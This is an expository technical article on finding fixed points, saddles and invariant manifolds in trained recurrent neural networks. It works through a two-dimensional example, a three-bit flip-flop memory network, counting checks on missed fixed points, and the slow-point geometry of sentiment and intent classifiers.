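# Saddle points and invariant manifolds inside trained recurrent networks

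## What attractors leave out, and how a saddle is found

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network with feedback connections, so the activity of its units depends on their activity a moment earlier as well as on the current input. Engineers use such networks for text, speech and other sequences, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks to obtain models of brain circuits that they can analyze in detail. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the outputs are right, but it does not prescribe how the network should produce them. Nobody can identify the method just by looking at the connection strengths, of which a fully connected network of 1,000 units has a million.

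One way to recover the method a trained network uses is to treat the network as a dynamical system, a rule that carries a present state into later ones. Its *state space* has one axis per hidden unit. The activity of the whole network at any moment is a point in this space, and the point traces out a trajectory as the network runs. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for where the point stops or nearly stops, and working out from the motion nearby how the network performs its task.

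The rule comes in two forms, which Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, set side by side in a survey of network families. In continuous time the network is a *flow*: an equation dx/dt = F(x, u) gives the velocity of the state x under the input u. In discrete time it is a *map*, x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)), which moves the state in jumps. The networks of Sussillo and Barak are flows of the form

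dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(xₖ) + Σₖ Bᵢₖ uₖ

Here each unit's activity decays on its own, the matrix W feeds back the other units' activity after it passes through a squashing function h, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and B brings in the inputs.

A *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant; for a flow, this means F = 0. The input matters because each constant input defines a different dynamical system. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a steady input, and the fixed points they found under each input existed only under that input. For tasks with brief input pulses, they set the input to zero and studied the network's behavior after a pulse ended.

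### What a list of attractors omits

An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, to which all nearby trajectories converge. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states whose trajectories converge to it. A tradition going back to Donald Hebb and John Hopfield describes neural computation in terms of attractors. The attractors of a decision network show which decisions it can reach, and those of a memory network are the memories it can hold.

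A list of attractors gives the possible endings, but not which starting states and inputs lead to each one. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, point out that inputs may push the state in any direction, so their effect depends on whether they push it across the *separatrix*, the boundary between basins. Two networks can have identical attractors but different boundaries, so the same pulse can reverse a decision in one and leave it unchanged in the other. The list also omits the route to the attractor and the time taken, which grows without limit as the starting state approaches the boundary.

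Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024) go further in *Biological computations*, arguing that theories of living computation should start from transients, the motion away from attractors. Their example is a growth-factor receptor network in cells with two stable states. If a first pulse of growth factor switches the network to its high state, it stays there and later pulses have no effect, although real cells keep responding as signals change. They also object on formal grounds that under a changing input the steady states themselves shift or disappear, so they are no longer solutions of the system. This objection is weaker for a trained network that receives short pulses or steady inputs, because the system stays the same between changes of input. Sussillo and Barak left continuously varying inputs as an extension of their method.

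### Saddles and the surfaces attached to them

Behavior near a fixed point depends on the *Jacobian*, the matrix J of partial derivatives of the update rule. In a flow, a small deviation d from a fixed point approximately obeys dd/dt = Jd. The deviation shrinks exponentially along eigenvectors of J whose eigenvalues have negative real parts and grows along those whose eigenvalues have positive real parts. A fixed point is an attractor if deviations shrink in every direction and a repeller if they grow in every direction. A *saddle point* attracts along some directions and repels along others, and its *index* is the number of unstable directions.

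The *stable manifold* of a saddle is the set of states that converge to it forwards in time. Its *unstable manifold* is the set of states that converge to it backwards in time, which are the states that trajectories leaving the saddle pass through. Both are *invariant manifolds*, curves or surfaces that trajectories starting on them never leave. In a network of N units, the stable manifold of an index-1 saddle has N − 1 dimensions, just enough to divide the space in two, as a surface divides a room. This is why the separatrix is often the stable manifold of an index-1 saddle. The stable manifold of an index-2 saddle has one dimension fewer and cannot divide the space by itself.

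States on either side of such a surface first travel along it towards the saddle, then separate along the two branches of the unstable manifold, which lead away in opposite directions. *Competition at a saddle* is this sorting of trajectories towards different outcomes. Sussillo and Barak describe an index-1 saddle as a funnel that gathers a large volume of state space through its many stable directions and sends it on to two attractors.

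In large systems, saddles may be the usual kind of fixed point. Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2014), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, reason that if each of N eigenvalues is equally likely to have a positive or a negative real part, a fixed point is an attractor with probability (½)^N and a saddle with probability 1 − (½)^(N−1). For N = 100, the chance of an attractor is about 10⁻³⁰. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, and it applies only loosely to trained networks. The decay term −xᵢ in the equation above shifts every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to the left by 1, which makes attractors more likely, and training creates attractors wherever a task requires lasting memory.

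### The speed function

Attractors are easy to find by running the network from many states until it stops moving. Running a flow backwards reverses every velocity and changes the sign of every eigenvalue, so repellers become attractors and a backward run ends at them. A saddle has growing directions whether the flow runs forwards or backwards. A forward run reaches it only from a state exactly on the stable manifold, which has zero volume, and in practice even a tiny rounding error then grows and carries the state away. A backward run has the same problem with the unstable manifold. A map can be run backwards only if each state has a single predecessor, and not every map has an inverse.

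Sussillo and Barak therefore searched with a motion other than the network's own. They defined the *speed function*

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is half the squared length of the velocity, the kinetic energy of a body of unit mass. As a sum of squares q is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points, whatever their index. A program that moves downhill on q can come to rest at a saddle as readily as at an attractor. The second derivatives explain this. At a fixed point the matrix of second derivatives of q is JᵀJ, the transposed Jacobian times the Jacobian, and such a product never has negative eigenvalues, even if J has eigenvalues of both signs. So q rises along the very directions in which the network runs away from the saddle.

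The gradient of q, JᵀF, is zero at fixed points, but it is also zero wherever Jᵀ maps a nonzero velocity F to zero. In high-dimensional networks, most local minima of q above zero arise this way. They are examples of *slow points*, states where q is small but not necessarily zero. A *ghost* is a slow point left where a pair of fixed points has vanished, and it still delays passing trajectories. Analysts use a numerical cut-off to tell fixed points from slow ones, but Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that such thresholds are subjective. The criticism applies more strongly to slow points, because they have no natural value of q at which an optimiser should stop, whereas at a true fixed point it can reduce q to the limit of the computer's precision (Sussillo and Barak set a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ for two of their networks).

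Because q has many minima, the search needs many starting states. Sussillo and Barak sampled theirs at random from the network's trajectories as it performed its task, using 600 for a memory network that uses saddles to switch between states. Later studies sampled states the same way, but in different numbers. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 for a network that classifies the sentiment of texts. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used 1,000, and accepted a state as a fixed point only if its speed was orders of magnitude lower than speeds in normal operation.

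Starting from visited states directs the search to the region that the network uses, but does not guarantee a complete list of fixed points. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) searched untrained random networks, starting its optimiser from between 1.5 and 10 billion random states, and still had to estimate the total number of fixed points from the rate at which further searching found new ones.

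### An example in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search on a system small enough to check by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The first velocity is zero if x₁ = ±1 or x₂ = 0, and the second if x₂ = x₁/2. Both conditions hold at three points: (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1). At the origin these become (0, 1) and (½, −1). The eigenvalues there solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0, which gives (−1 ± √3)/2, or about 0.366 and −1.366, so the origin is a saddle of index 1. At each of the other two points the rows are (−1, 0) and (½, −1). Both eigenvalues are −1, so both points are attractors.

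The speed function is q = ½[x₂²(1 − x₁²)² + (x₁/2 − x₂)²]. At the origin, its matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues of about 0.12 and 2.13. Both are positive, so the saddle of the flow lies at the bottom of an elongated bowl in q. From trajectories alone, an observer would suspect a saddle somewhere between the two attractors but would not know its location. Sussillo and Barak minimised q from several states on trajectories that passed near the suspected saddle, and two of the minimisations ended at the origin.

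Minimising q locates the saddle but not the boundary. Between the lines x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, the separatrix of this system is the stable manifold of the origin, a curve that passes close to (0.3, −0.422). There q is about 0.24, a value that does not distinguish the point from its neighbours on either side. Dabholkar and Barak make the same observation about q in general, which is why they seek a different function that vanishes on the whole boundary.

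### How long a trajectory stays near a saddle

Close to the origin a state has two coordinates that evolve separately, one along the stable eigenvector and one along the unstable. The stable coordinate shrinks as e^(−1.366t), and the unstable coordinate grows as e^(0.366t). Suppose a trajectory enters the neighbourhood at a distance δ from the stable manifold, measured along the unstable direction. It has left when δe^(λt) reaches some fixed size κ, where λ is the unstable eigenvalue. Solving for t gives

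T = (1/λ) ln(κ/δ)

With κ = 1 this is (1/λ) ln(1/δ), which is about 12.6 time units for λ = 0.366 and δ = 0.01. In that time the stable coordinate shrinks by a factor of nearly thirty million, so the trajectory leaves almost exactly along the unstable manifold, whatever direction it came from.

Kuehn and colleagues derive the same formula and argue that it also holds for nonlinear systems, provided the passage runs close enough to the stable and unstable manifolds. The constant κ is a matter of convention. If the neighbourhood ends at 0.5, the time drops to 10.7, but every tenfold reduction of δ still adds 6.3 time units in this example. *From Transition-State Geometry to Gap Times* (2026), on chemical reactions, writes the result as (1/λ) ln(1/δ) plus a bounded term. It excludes the saddle itself and the states on its stable manifold, where δ is zero and the trajectory need never leave.

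Noise removes those exceptions. For a cycle of saddles, each connected to the next, *On designing heteroclinic networks from graphs* (2013) reports a mean passage time of (1/λ) log(h/ζ) plus a bounded term. Here h is the size of the neighbourhood, and ζ, the strength of the noise, replaces δ. Even a trajectory aimed straight at the saddle leaves after a limited time, and the noise may determine which branch it takes.

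The formula also shows how a saddle separates nearby trajectories. Suppose two trajectories enter the neighbourhood of the origin together, one 0.01 to the right of the stable manifold and the other 0.01 to the left. Halfway through their stay, after 6.3 time units, they are still only 0.2 apart. One eventually arrives at (1, ½) and the other at (−1, −½), more than 2 apart. An input pulse that shifts the state by 0.02 can therefore reverse the outcome if it comes at the entrance to the saddle, whereas the same pulse has no lasting effect on a state close to an attractor.

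A long stay near a saddle is easy to mistake for arrival at an attractor, especially if the analyst stops each run once the motion falls below some threshold. Kuehn and colleagues suggest a check that needs only the recorded trajectory. The logarithm of the distance between successive states falls linearly with time as the state approaches the saddle and rises linearly as it leaves, and the slope of the rise estimates λ. In their simulation of a saddle with weak noise, two fits gave 0.51 and 0.57, compared with a true value of 0.5.

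### Networks that run in steps

Most networks in machine learning are maps, which have a different stability test from flows. At each step the Jacobian multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector by the eigenvalue μ, so the deviation shrinks if μ lies inside the unit circle (|μ| < 1) and grows if it lies outside. A saddle has eigenvalues of both kinds. Sampling the two-dimensional flow once per time unit turns its eigenvalues 0.366 and −1.366 into e^0.366 ≈ 1.44 and e^(−1.366) ≈ 0.26. A trajectory stays near the saddle for about ln(1/δ)/ln|μ| steps, where μ is the eigenvalue outside the unit circle. For δ = 0.01 this is again 12.6. The speed function becomes q(x) = ½|F(x, u) − x|², half the squared length of one step.

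Maps can also return to a state after several steps. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) treat a state that recurs every m steps as a fixed point of the map applied m times, with its own stable and unstable manifolds. They note that if the map has no inverse, the stable manifold may consist of disconnected pieces, which makes it hard to trace.

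The Continuous Thought Machine, a recent image classifier, illustrates why the analyst must hold the input constant. It updates a recurrent state over internal steps called ticks, and the memory that drives the recurrence changes with every tick. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) freezes this memory at each tick and finds a strongly attracting fixed point, with a median of 0.15 for the largest |μ|. By the next tick the fixed point has moved, and the state follows it one update behind without settling. An untrained machine also has an attracting fixed point at every tick, so this attraction is not a sign of learning. The effect of training must lie elsewhere, for instance in the path along which the fixed point moves.

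### Curved manifolds and flat subspaces

Analysts often reduce recorded activity to a few dimensions by principal component analysis, known in mechanics as proper orthogonal decomposition, which finds the flat subspace that captures the most variance. Trajectories that start in a flat subspace generally leave it, so the subspace is generally not an invariant manifold, though it can look like one. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Model Reduction to Spectral Submanifolds via Oblique Projection* (2025) names this as the technique's main limitation for building smaller models of nonlinear systems. According to *Manifold learning techniques and model reduction applied to dissipative PDEs* (2010), the number of components usually reflects the error that the analyst tolerates and is a poor guide to the dimension of a curved surface. For example, a one-dimensional curve that bends through three dimensions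 needs three components.

In the two-dimensional system, the three fixed points lie on the line x₂ = x₁/2, and principal component analysis of those points returns this line. Elsewhere on the line, dx₂/dt is zero but dx₁/dt is not, so a state placed there immediately moves off it horizontally. The saddle's unstable manifold, the invariant curve that joins it to the attractors, instead leaves the origin with a slope of 0.366 and bends upwards to reach (1, ½). Principal components are still useful for plotting, with some care. Sussillo and Barak plotted their memory network on the first three, but the input pulses moved the state in directions that the plot did not contain.

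Eigenvectors have the same limitation away from the fixed point. Marraffa and colleagues note that the flat subspaces spanned by eigenvectors are generally not invariant when the dynamics are nonlinear; the invariant manifold is only tangent to them at the fixed point. In the example, the stable eigenvector at the origin gives the straight line x₂ = −1.366x₁. At x₁ = 0.3, this line is at x₂ = −0.410, while the true boundary is at −0.422. The state (0.3, −0.415) lies between the two, so treating the line as the boundary would place it in the basin of (−1, −½), but the flow carries it to (1, ½).

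## A memory network that switches through saddles

Sussillo and Barak found a role for saddles in a three-bit memory network, or flip-flop. The network has three inputs, each paired with an output. Each input is usually silent but delivers a brief pulse of +1 or −1 at random times. Its output must take the sign of the latest pulse and hold it until a pulse of the opposite sign arrives, ignoring pulses on the other two inputs. The three outputs have 2³ = 8 possible combinations of signs, and each combination is a memory. A pulse can flip any of the three bits in each memory, so there are 8 × 3 = 24 one-bit transitions.

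The network consists of 1,000 randomly connected units, and its three outputs feed back into them. Sussillo and Barak trained it with FORCE, a method Sussillo and Larry Abbott published in 2009 for networks with chaotic activity. Here FORCE changed only the 3,000 weights from the units to the outputs and left the million random connections as they were. Because the outputs feed back into the units, changing these weights has the same effect on the dynamics as adding a rank-3 matrix to the random connections. Such a matrix acts through only three patterns of activity.

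After training, they drove the network through all the transitions and minimised q at zero input, starting from 600 of the states it had visited. The searches found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory, and two have four unstable directions. The other 16 are saddles of index 1.

Sussillo and Barak then started the network just off each unstable point to see where that point's unstable directions lead. Trajectories from the index-1 saddles ran to the attractors that hold the memories. Trajectories from the two index-4 points reached three memories and had no obvious use for the task. Ordinary trajectories should rarely come close to an index-4 point, because the state would have to be finely adjusted in four directions at once.

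### Raising the pulse in steps

To test whether the network switches through its saddles, Sussillo and Barak took one transition, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), and raised the amplitude of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. With weak pulses, the state moved away from the first memory and then returned. As the pulses grew stronger, the trajectories passed closer to one saddle, until the state switched to the second memory.

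Much of this result follows from geometry alone. If the weakest pulse leaves the state in one basin and the strongest puts it in another, some amplitude in between must put it on the boundary. If that boundary is the stable manifold of an index-1 saddle, trajectories close to the boundary must pass near the saddle. The test adds to this by showing which of the 16 saddles governs this transition. It is weaker evidence about normal operation, because a full pulse carries the state beyond the boundary, and the state would then converge to the new attractor even if it did not pass close to the saddle.

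The test also covers only one of the 24 transitions. Reversing the sign of every activity and every input reverses every velocity, so the result also holds for the mirror-image transition, from (1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1), but the other 22 could differ.

A stronger intervention would change the state or the saddle as well as the input. An experimenter could wait until a trajectory is near the saddle, then push the state slightly along the unstable eigenvector, towards the other side of the boundary. That push should reverse the outcome, while a push of the same size along a stable eigenvector should not. Changing the connections so that the saddle moves but the attractors stay almost in place should shift the amplitude at which the memory switches. The experimenter could also check the timing using only the original pulses. Each time the amplitude comes ten times closer to the threshold, the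 state should stay near the saddle for (ln 10)/λ longer, with λ taken from the Jacobian at the saddle.

### Saddles that nobody designed

The eight memories correspond to the corners of a cube, and a one-bit transition runs along an edge. One saddle per edge could serve the transition in both directions, and a cube has 12 edges, but the search found 16 saddles. Sussillo and Barak report that some pairs of attractors have more than one saddle between them. They contrast this with networks designed to store eight patterns, such as those of John Hopfield and David Tank (1986), which have no redundant saddles.

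Training penalises wrong outputs, and an extra saddle between two memories need not cause any. The extra saddles plausibly come from the random connections that FORCE left unchanged, though nobody has tested this in the flip-flop. When two saddles lie between the same memories, each governs its own part of the boundary. A pulse that arrives before the state has settled may cross a different part from one that arrives later. If an experimenter removes one saddle, the memory may still switch through the other.

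A much smaller network of another type also switches between memories through saddles. Matthew Golub and Sussillo trained a 16-unit LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, on the same task as an example for their software. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page, the search again found eight attractors, one for each memory, with saddles between them.

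### What the search missed

Two counting arguments can check whether the list of 26 fixed points is complete without further searching. The first uses the mirror symmetry at zero input, where the mirror image of a fixed point is also a fixed point with the same index. The origin is a fixed point and its own mirror image, while the others come in pairs, so a complete list has an odd number of entries. Since 26 is even, at least one fixed point is missing.

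The second argument shows that more are missing. The squashing function bounds the feedback, so the decay term outweighs it far from the origin, and the velocity points inwards everywhere on a large enough sphere. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem then implies that the number of fixed points with an even index minus the number with an odd index equals 1, provided that no Jacobian at a fixed point has a zero eigenvalue. A one-bit memory with two attractors and one saddle satisfies this, as 2 − 1 = 1. So do three such memories side by side, which have 3³ = 27 fixed points.

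| Index | Found in the flip-flop | Three independent one-bit memories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (attractors) | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 27 |
| Even minus odd | −6 | 1 |

The flip-flop list gives −6, but the theorem requires 1. If the count of 16 index-1 saddles is right, the search missed at least seven fixed points with an even index, most likely index 2. When two saddles share a boundary, states on the boundary flow to one saddle or the other, and the stable manifold of an index-2 point typically separates the two groups. In the system of three independent memories, the six index-2 points lie at the centres of the cube's faces, away from the edges that one-bit transitions follow. Searches that start from such transitions would easily miss points like these. Missing them hardly affects the account of one-bit switching, but they could matter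 if pulses arrive on two inputs at nearly the same time.

### Tolerances and duplicates

Golub and Sussillo released the FixedPointFinder software in 2018. The user supplies a trained network, a set of starting states and a constant input, which may differ between starting states. The program runs a local minimisation from each starting state and returns the points it finds and their Jacobians. Earlier versions included tests on networks with known fixed points, but according to Ecosyste.ms, these tests stopped working after upgrades to other packages in 2022 and 2023.

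The code of rnntoolkit, a separate library with a search program of the same name, shows the later steps in detail. By default, the program stops when every search has either brought q below 10⁻¹² or stopped improving, or after 5,000 iterations at most. It then merges points that agree to within 10⁻³ and discards those far from the starting states. It does not check q again, so a search that stalls at a slow point or runs out of iterations can add a false fixed point to the list unless the user filters the results. Discarding distant points removes stray results, but it can also remove genuine fixed points in regions that the network did not visit.

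The right tolerance on q depends on how long the network runs. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a study of networks that classify users' requests, treats points with q below 10⁻⁸ as approximate fixed points. In a network that runs in steps, the state at such a point moves less than 0.00014 per step. At that speed it would take about 7,000 steps to move a distance of 1, so the point is effectively fixed over a short request.

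A loose tolerance can still make the count of fixed points wrong. Suppose deviations along the slowest direction shrink by 10% per step. A point that moves 0.00014 per step can then lie 0.0014 from the true fixed point, so two searches that stop on opposite sides of it can end up 0.0028 apart. A program that merges only points within 10⁻³ of each other would count them as two fixed points. The merging distance must therefore be larger than the search error but smaller than the distance between neighbouring fixed points. Another library, canns, measures distance over the state and the input together, so it does not merge equal states found under different inputs. It keeps the point with the lowest q from each group of duplicates.

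### Following a curve through the fixed points

More starting states improve the coverage, but each search still ends at whichever minimum lies downhill. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, follow a curve instead. They choose a direction c in state space and look for all states whose velocity is parallel to it:

F(x) = αc

for some number α. They call this set of states a *directional fibre*. At a fixed point the velocity is zero, which satisfies the equation with α = 0 whatever the choice of c, so every fixed point lies on every fibre. The equation has N components and N + 1 unknowns, the N coordinates of x and α, so its solutions generally form curves. A program that travels along such a curve reaches a fixed point each time α becomes zero.

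In the two-dimensional system of the previous section, whether following a fibre finds every fixed point depends on the direction c. For the horizontal direction c = (1, 0), the fibre is the line x₂ = x₁/2, on which α = (1 − x₁²)x₁/2. This is zero at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1, so a single pass along the line finds both attractors and the saddle. For c = (−0.36, 1), the fibre is x₂ = −0.18x₁/(0.64 − x₁²), which breaks at x₁ = ±0.8 into three separate curves with one fixed point on each. A program that follows the fibre from the origin would find only the saddle.

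At each step the program moves a short way along the tangent and then uses Newton's method to return to the curve. Katz and Reggia studied networks with the update Δv = tanh(Wv) − v. If the connection matrix W is invertible, they can calculate a step size small enough to guarantee that the program neither jumps to another stretch of the curve nor turns back. The flip-flop's fixed points at zero input are equivalent to those of such a network (substitute v = tanh(x)), so in principle one could use the method to search for the missing ones.

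Katz and Reggia compared tracing the fibres with an existing solver that descends to minima of the speed. In one network of 64 units, tracing the fibre found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, and the solver found 476 that tracing missed. Neither list was close to complete, and the combined list may also be incomplete. For networks of piecewise-linear units, exact enumeration can avoid this uncertainty.

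These counts depend on telling fixed points from slow ones, because rounding errors leave a small computed velocity even at a true fixed point. Katz and Reggia calculated the largest velocity that rounding alone could produce at each point, rather than choosing a cut-off by hand, and rejected any point that exceeded it. Every point on the fibres was well below this limit. The solver's results included some borderline cases, at most 86 in the network of 64 units. In that network, the fixed points found only by the fibre outnumber those found only by the solver by 218, so the borderline cases would make up less than half of the difference even if all of them were distinct fixed points. Katz and Reggia treated two points as duplicates only if every coordinate agreed to within 2⁻²¹, a tolerance about 2,000 times smaller than the default in rnntoolkit.

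### Saddles that appear during learning

Sussillo and Barak analyzed the flip-flop after training, so their results do not show when its saddles arose. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) followed a network of 81 neurons while it learned. A Hopfield network has symmetric connections and stores memories as attractors. This one learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together. It was trained on six random patterns of +1 and −1. Each pattern drove the network for 12 time units, and the cycle repeated until 6,000 time units had passed.

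To find out which memories existed at a given moment, Essex and colleagues froze the connections at that moment, removed the input and studied the resulting flow. They found that memories appear and disappear through *bifurcations*, changes in the number or stability of a system's attractors and other invariant sets as a parameter varies. The same bifurcations explain why the network abruptly loses memories while still learning one set of patterns and why it forgets them after switching to another.

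The balance of even and odd indices holds for this network too. The initial connection weights lie within 0.01 of zero, too weak to support any fixed point other than the origin. As training adds attractors, it must also add fixed points of odd index or remove other fixed points of even index. A network that ends with eight attractors, such as the flip-flop, needs at least seven fixed points of odd index, so some saddles are unavoidable.

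There is also a general reason to expect index-1 saddles on the basin boundaries of a Hopfield network. Its connections are symmetric, so a quantity called the energy decreases along every trajectory, and the lowest crossing between two neighbouring basins is typically an index-1 saddle, like a pass between two valleys. This argument does not apply to the flip-flop, because its random connections are not symmetric. The evidence for its saddles comes from the search and the pulse test.

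Essex and colleagues also plotted cross-sections of an energy landscape through two of the attractors, which appear at the bottom of hollows. An index-1 saddle can look the same, because the energy around it rises in 80 of the 81 directions and a cross-section may miss the one direction in which it falls. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian distinguish attractors from saddles, and learned boundary functions offer another way to locate the boundary.

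The Hopfield network has the same mirror symmetry as the flip-flop, so any attractor that stores one of the six random patterns has a mirror image that stores the pattern with every sign reversed. This reversed pattern was almost certainly not in the training set, whereas the mirror image of each flip-flop memory is another memory that the task requires.

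## Text classifiers that sort sentences by saddles and lines of fixed points

The flip-flop has no input most of the time, so its zero-input fixed points describe most of its behaviour. A text classifier, by contrast, receives a new word at every step and must label the text when it ends. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the fixed-point search to networks that label reviews as positive or negative. Later studies of text classifiers build on their approach.

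The researchers trained an LSTM, two simpler gated networks (the GRU and the UGRNN) and a *vanilla* network, which has no gates. They trained each kind on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

### A line that holds a running total

A search at zero input in an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews found about 500 points with speeds below the chosen threshold. At the threshold speed, a typical unit would drift by less than 0.02 over a review of average length (about 175 words), so the points are effectively fixed for that long.

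They lie along a curve through the region that the state visits during reviews. The state sets out from a central position. A word such as "amazing" moves it towards one end of the curve, "horrible" moves it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it. The curve runs in nearly the same direction as the *readout vector*, the weights that turn the state into an output, so the position along the curve at the last word decides the label. Such a curve is a *line attractor*: it attracts states from the side, but a state on it stays where it is. (Researchers dispute this description for some decision networks.)

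### How eigenvectors select what to accumulate

Close to one of these points, a deviation Δh from it approximately obeys

Δh(t) = J Δh(t−1) + K x(t)

Here J is the Jacobian with respect to the state, K is the matrix of partial derivatives with respect to the input, and x is the vector that represents the current word. A word that arrives k steps before the end contributes

Σₐ λₐᵏ (ℓₐ · Kx) rₐ

to the final state. The word first pushes the state by Kx. The left eigenvector ℓₐ determines how much of this push enters mode a, the factor λₐᵏ determines how much of it survives until the end, and the right eigenvector rₐ gives the direction in which it survives. Left and right eigenvectors differ unless J has a special form, such as symmetry.

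A two-unit example shows why the difference between left and right eigenvectors matters. Let J have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.5). For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is (1, 0) and the left is (1, 2). A push of (0, 1) is perpendicular to the line of fixed points, but it becomes (1, 0.5) after one step, (1.5, 0.25) after two, and eventually approaches (2, 0), which is on the line. A push of (2, −1) points partly along the line, but it halves at every step and decays to zero because its dot product with the left eigenvector is zero.

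In the LSTM, the dot products of positive and negative words with the leading left eigenvector had opposite signs, and those of neutral words were near zero. The leading right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. At the end of a 175-word review, the slowest mode therefore retains about 84% of the first word's effect, while the next two retain about 17%.

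With an eigenvalue so close to 1, a word has almost the same effect wherever it occurs, so the network mostly counts positive and negative words. A *bag-of-words* classifier also does this, by adding up one weight per word and ignoring word order. It reached 93.4% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 95.8% for the best network, a GRU. On IMDB it reached 88.5% and beat all four networks. Counting therefore accounts for most of the performance, though not all of it on Yelp.

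Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a similar line in nearly all twelve combinations of architecture and dataset. One exception was the vanilla network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. They analyzed only the best-performing network for each combination, so their results do not show how often training produces a line.

### More than two classes

If a text belongs to exactly one of N classes, adding the same amount to every class score does not change which class wins, so the network needs to retain only N − 1 numbers. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found slow points arranged in N − 1 dimensions, forming a triangle for three classes of news article and a tetrahedron for four. With artificial texts in up to ten classes, N − 1 dimensions captured more than 95% of the variance of the network's states.

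The arrangement of the slow points varied with the kind of label. In networks trained on reviews rated from one to five stars, the slow points lay in a plane, with one direction roughly corresponding to how positive a word is and another to how intense it is. In networks trained on artificial data with two labels that could apply independently, the slow points formed a square. Nearly all the eigenvalues at the slow points were inside the unit circle, so saddles played no visible role in these networks.

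### Separate attractors with saddles between them

By this rule, a network that sorts texts into seven classes should have slow points that fill a six-dimensional region. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) found a different structure in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*. They used SNIPS, a set of 14,484 requests to a voice assistant, each labeled with one of seven about equally common *intents*, such as playing music or rating a book. With the input set to zero, they searched for approximate fixed points starting from more than 25,000 states the network had visited, and classified the points they found by the eigenvalues of the Jacobian.

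| Network | Attractors | Index-1 saddles | Saddles of higher index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, the 2026 extended version, reports the same counts, so it is not an independent replication. The difference from the sentiment networks may come from the length of the texts. The requests that the 2024 paper traces through state space have five to seven words, and a network that has to store a few words for a few steps has little need for a line of fixed points that can hold its state for hundreds of steps.

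Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues plotted the fixed points of the 10-unit GRU and described an index-1 saddle between each pair of attractors, with the single index-2 saddle among them. This can hold only for neighbouring attractors, because five attractors form ten pairs and there are only six index-1 saddles. The counts for the 16-unit GRU fit a triangle with an attractor at each corner, an index-1 saddle on each side and the index-2 saddle in the middle. A state near the middle could then reach any of the three attractors.

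The rule used for the flip-flop, that fixed points of even index outnumber those of odd index by one, also applies to these maps if all unstable eigenvalues are real and greater than 1. The 16-unit GRU satisfies it, since 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The 10-unit GRU gives 5 − 6 + 1 = 0, and a second index-2 saddle that the search missed would correct this. Even without the condition on unstable eigenvalues, the total number of fixed points must be odd if no eigenvalue is exactly 1, because the update maps a bounded region into itself. The search found 12 in the 10-unit GRU, so it either missed a fixed point or accepted a false one.

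In all four networks, the attractors lie furthest from the origin on average, the index-1 saddles somewhat closer, and the index-2 saddles closest. The distances themselves are hard to interpret because the attractors of the 10-unit GRU have an average distance of 3.72, while with the usual activities between −1 and 1 no state can be further than √10 ≈ 3.16 from zero. The projection applied before measuring the distances may have moved the origin or changed the scale.

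### More classes than attractors

All four networks have fewer attractors than intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe the number of intents as an upper bound on the number of attractors, but this is only an observation about these four networks. A network could exceed the bound without making errors if several attractors gave the same label.

A network can separate seven intents with three attractors because it has to give a label only once, at the last word. The output layer then takes the dot product of the state with seven readout vectors, one for each intent, and picks the intent with the largest result. The readout vectors divide the state space into seven regions, whatever the attractors are. Two dimensions are enough, since seven readout vectors of equal length pointing in evenly spaced directions in a plane each give the largest dot product in a sector of about 51 degrees.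 The basins of attraction divide the same space differently, according to where the state would go if the network continued without input.

The final states of the test requests support this explanation. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* clustered them into seven groups, which had a silhouette score of 0.77 for a 16-unit GRU. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points are much closer to their own group than to the next. The paper set the number of groups in advance, so the score alone does not show that seven is the right number. The readout vectors are better evidence, because each points nearly at the centre of a different group, with an average cosine of 0.95 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction).

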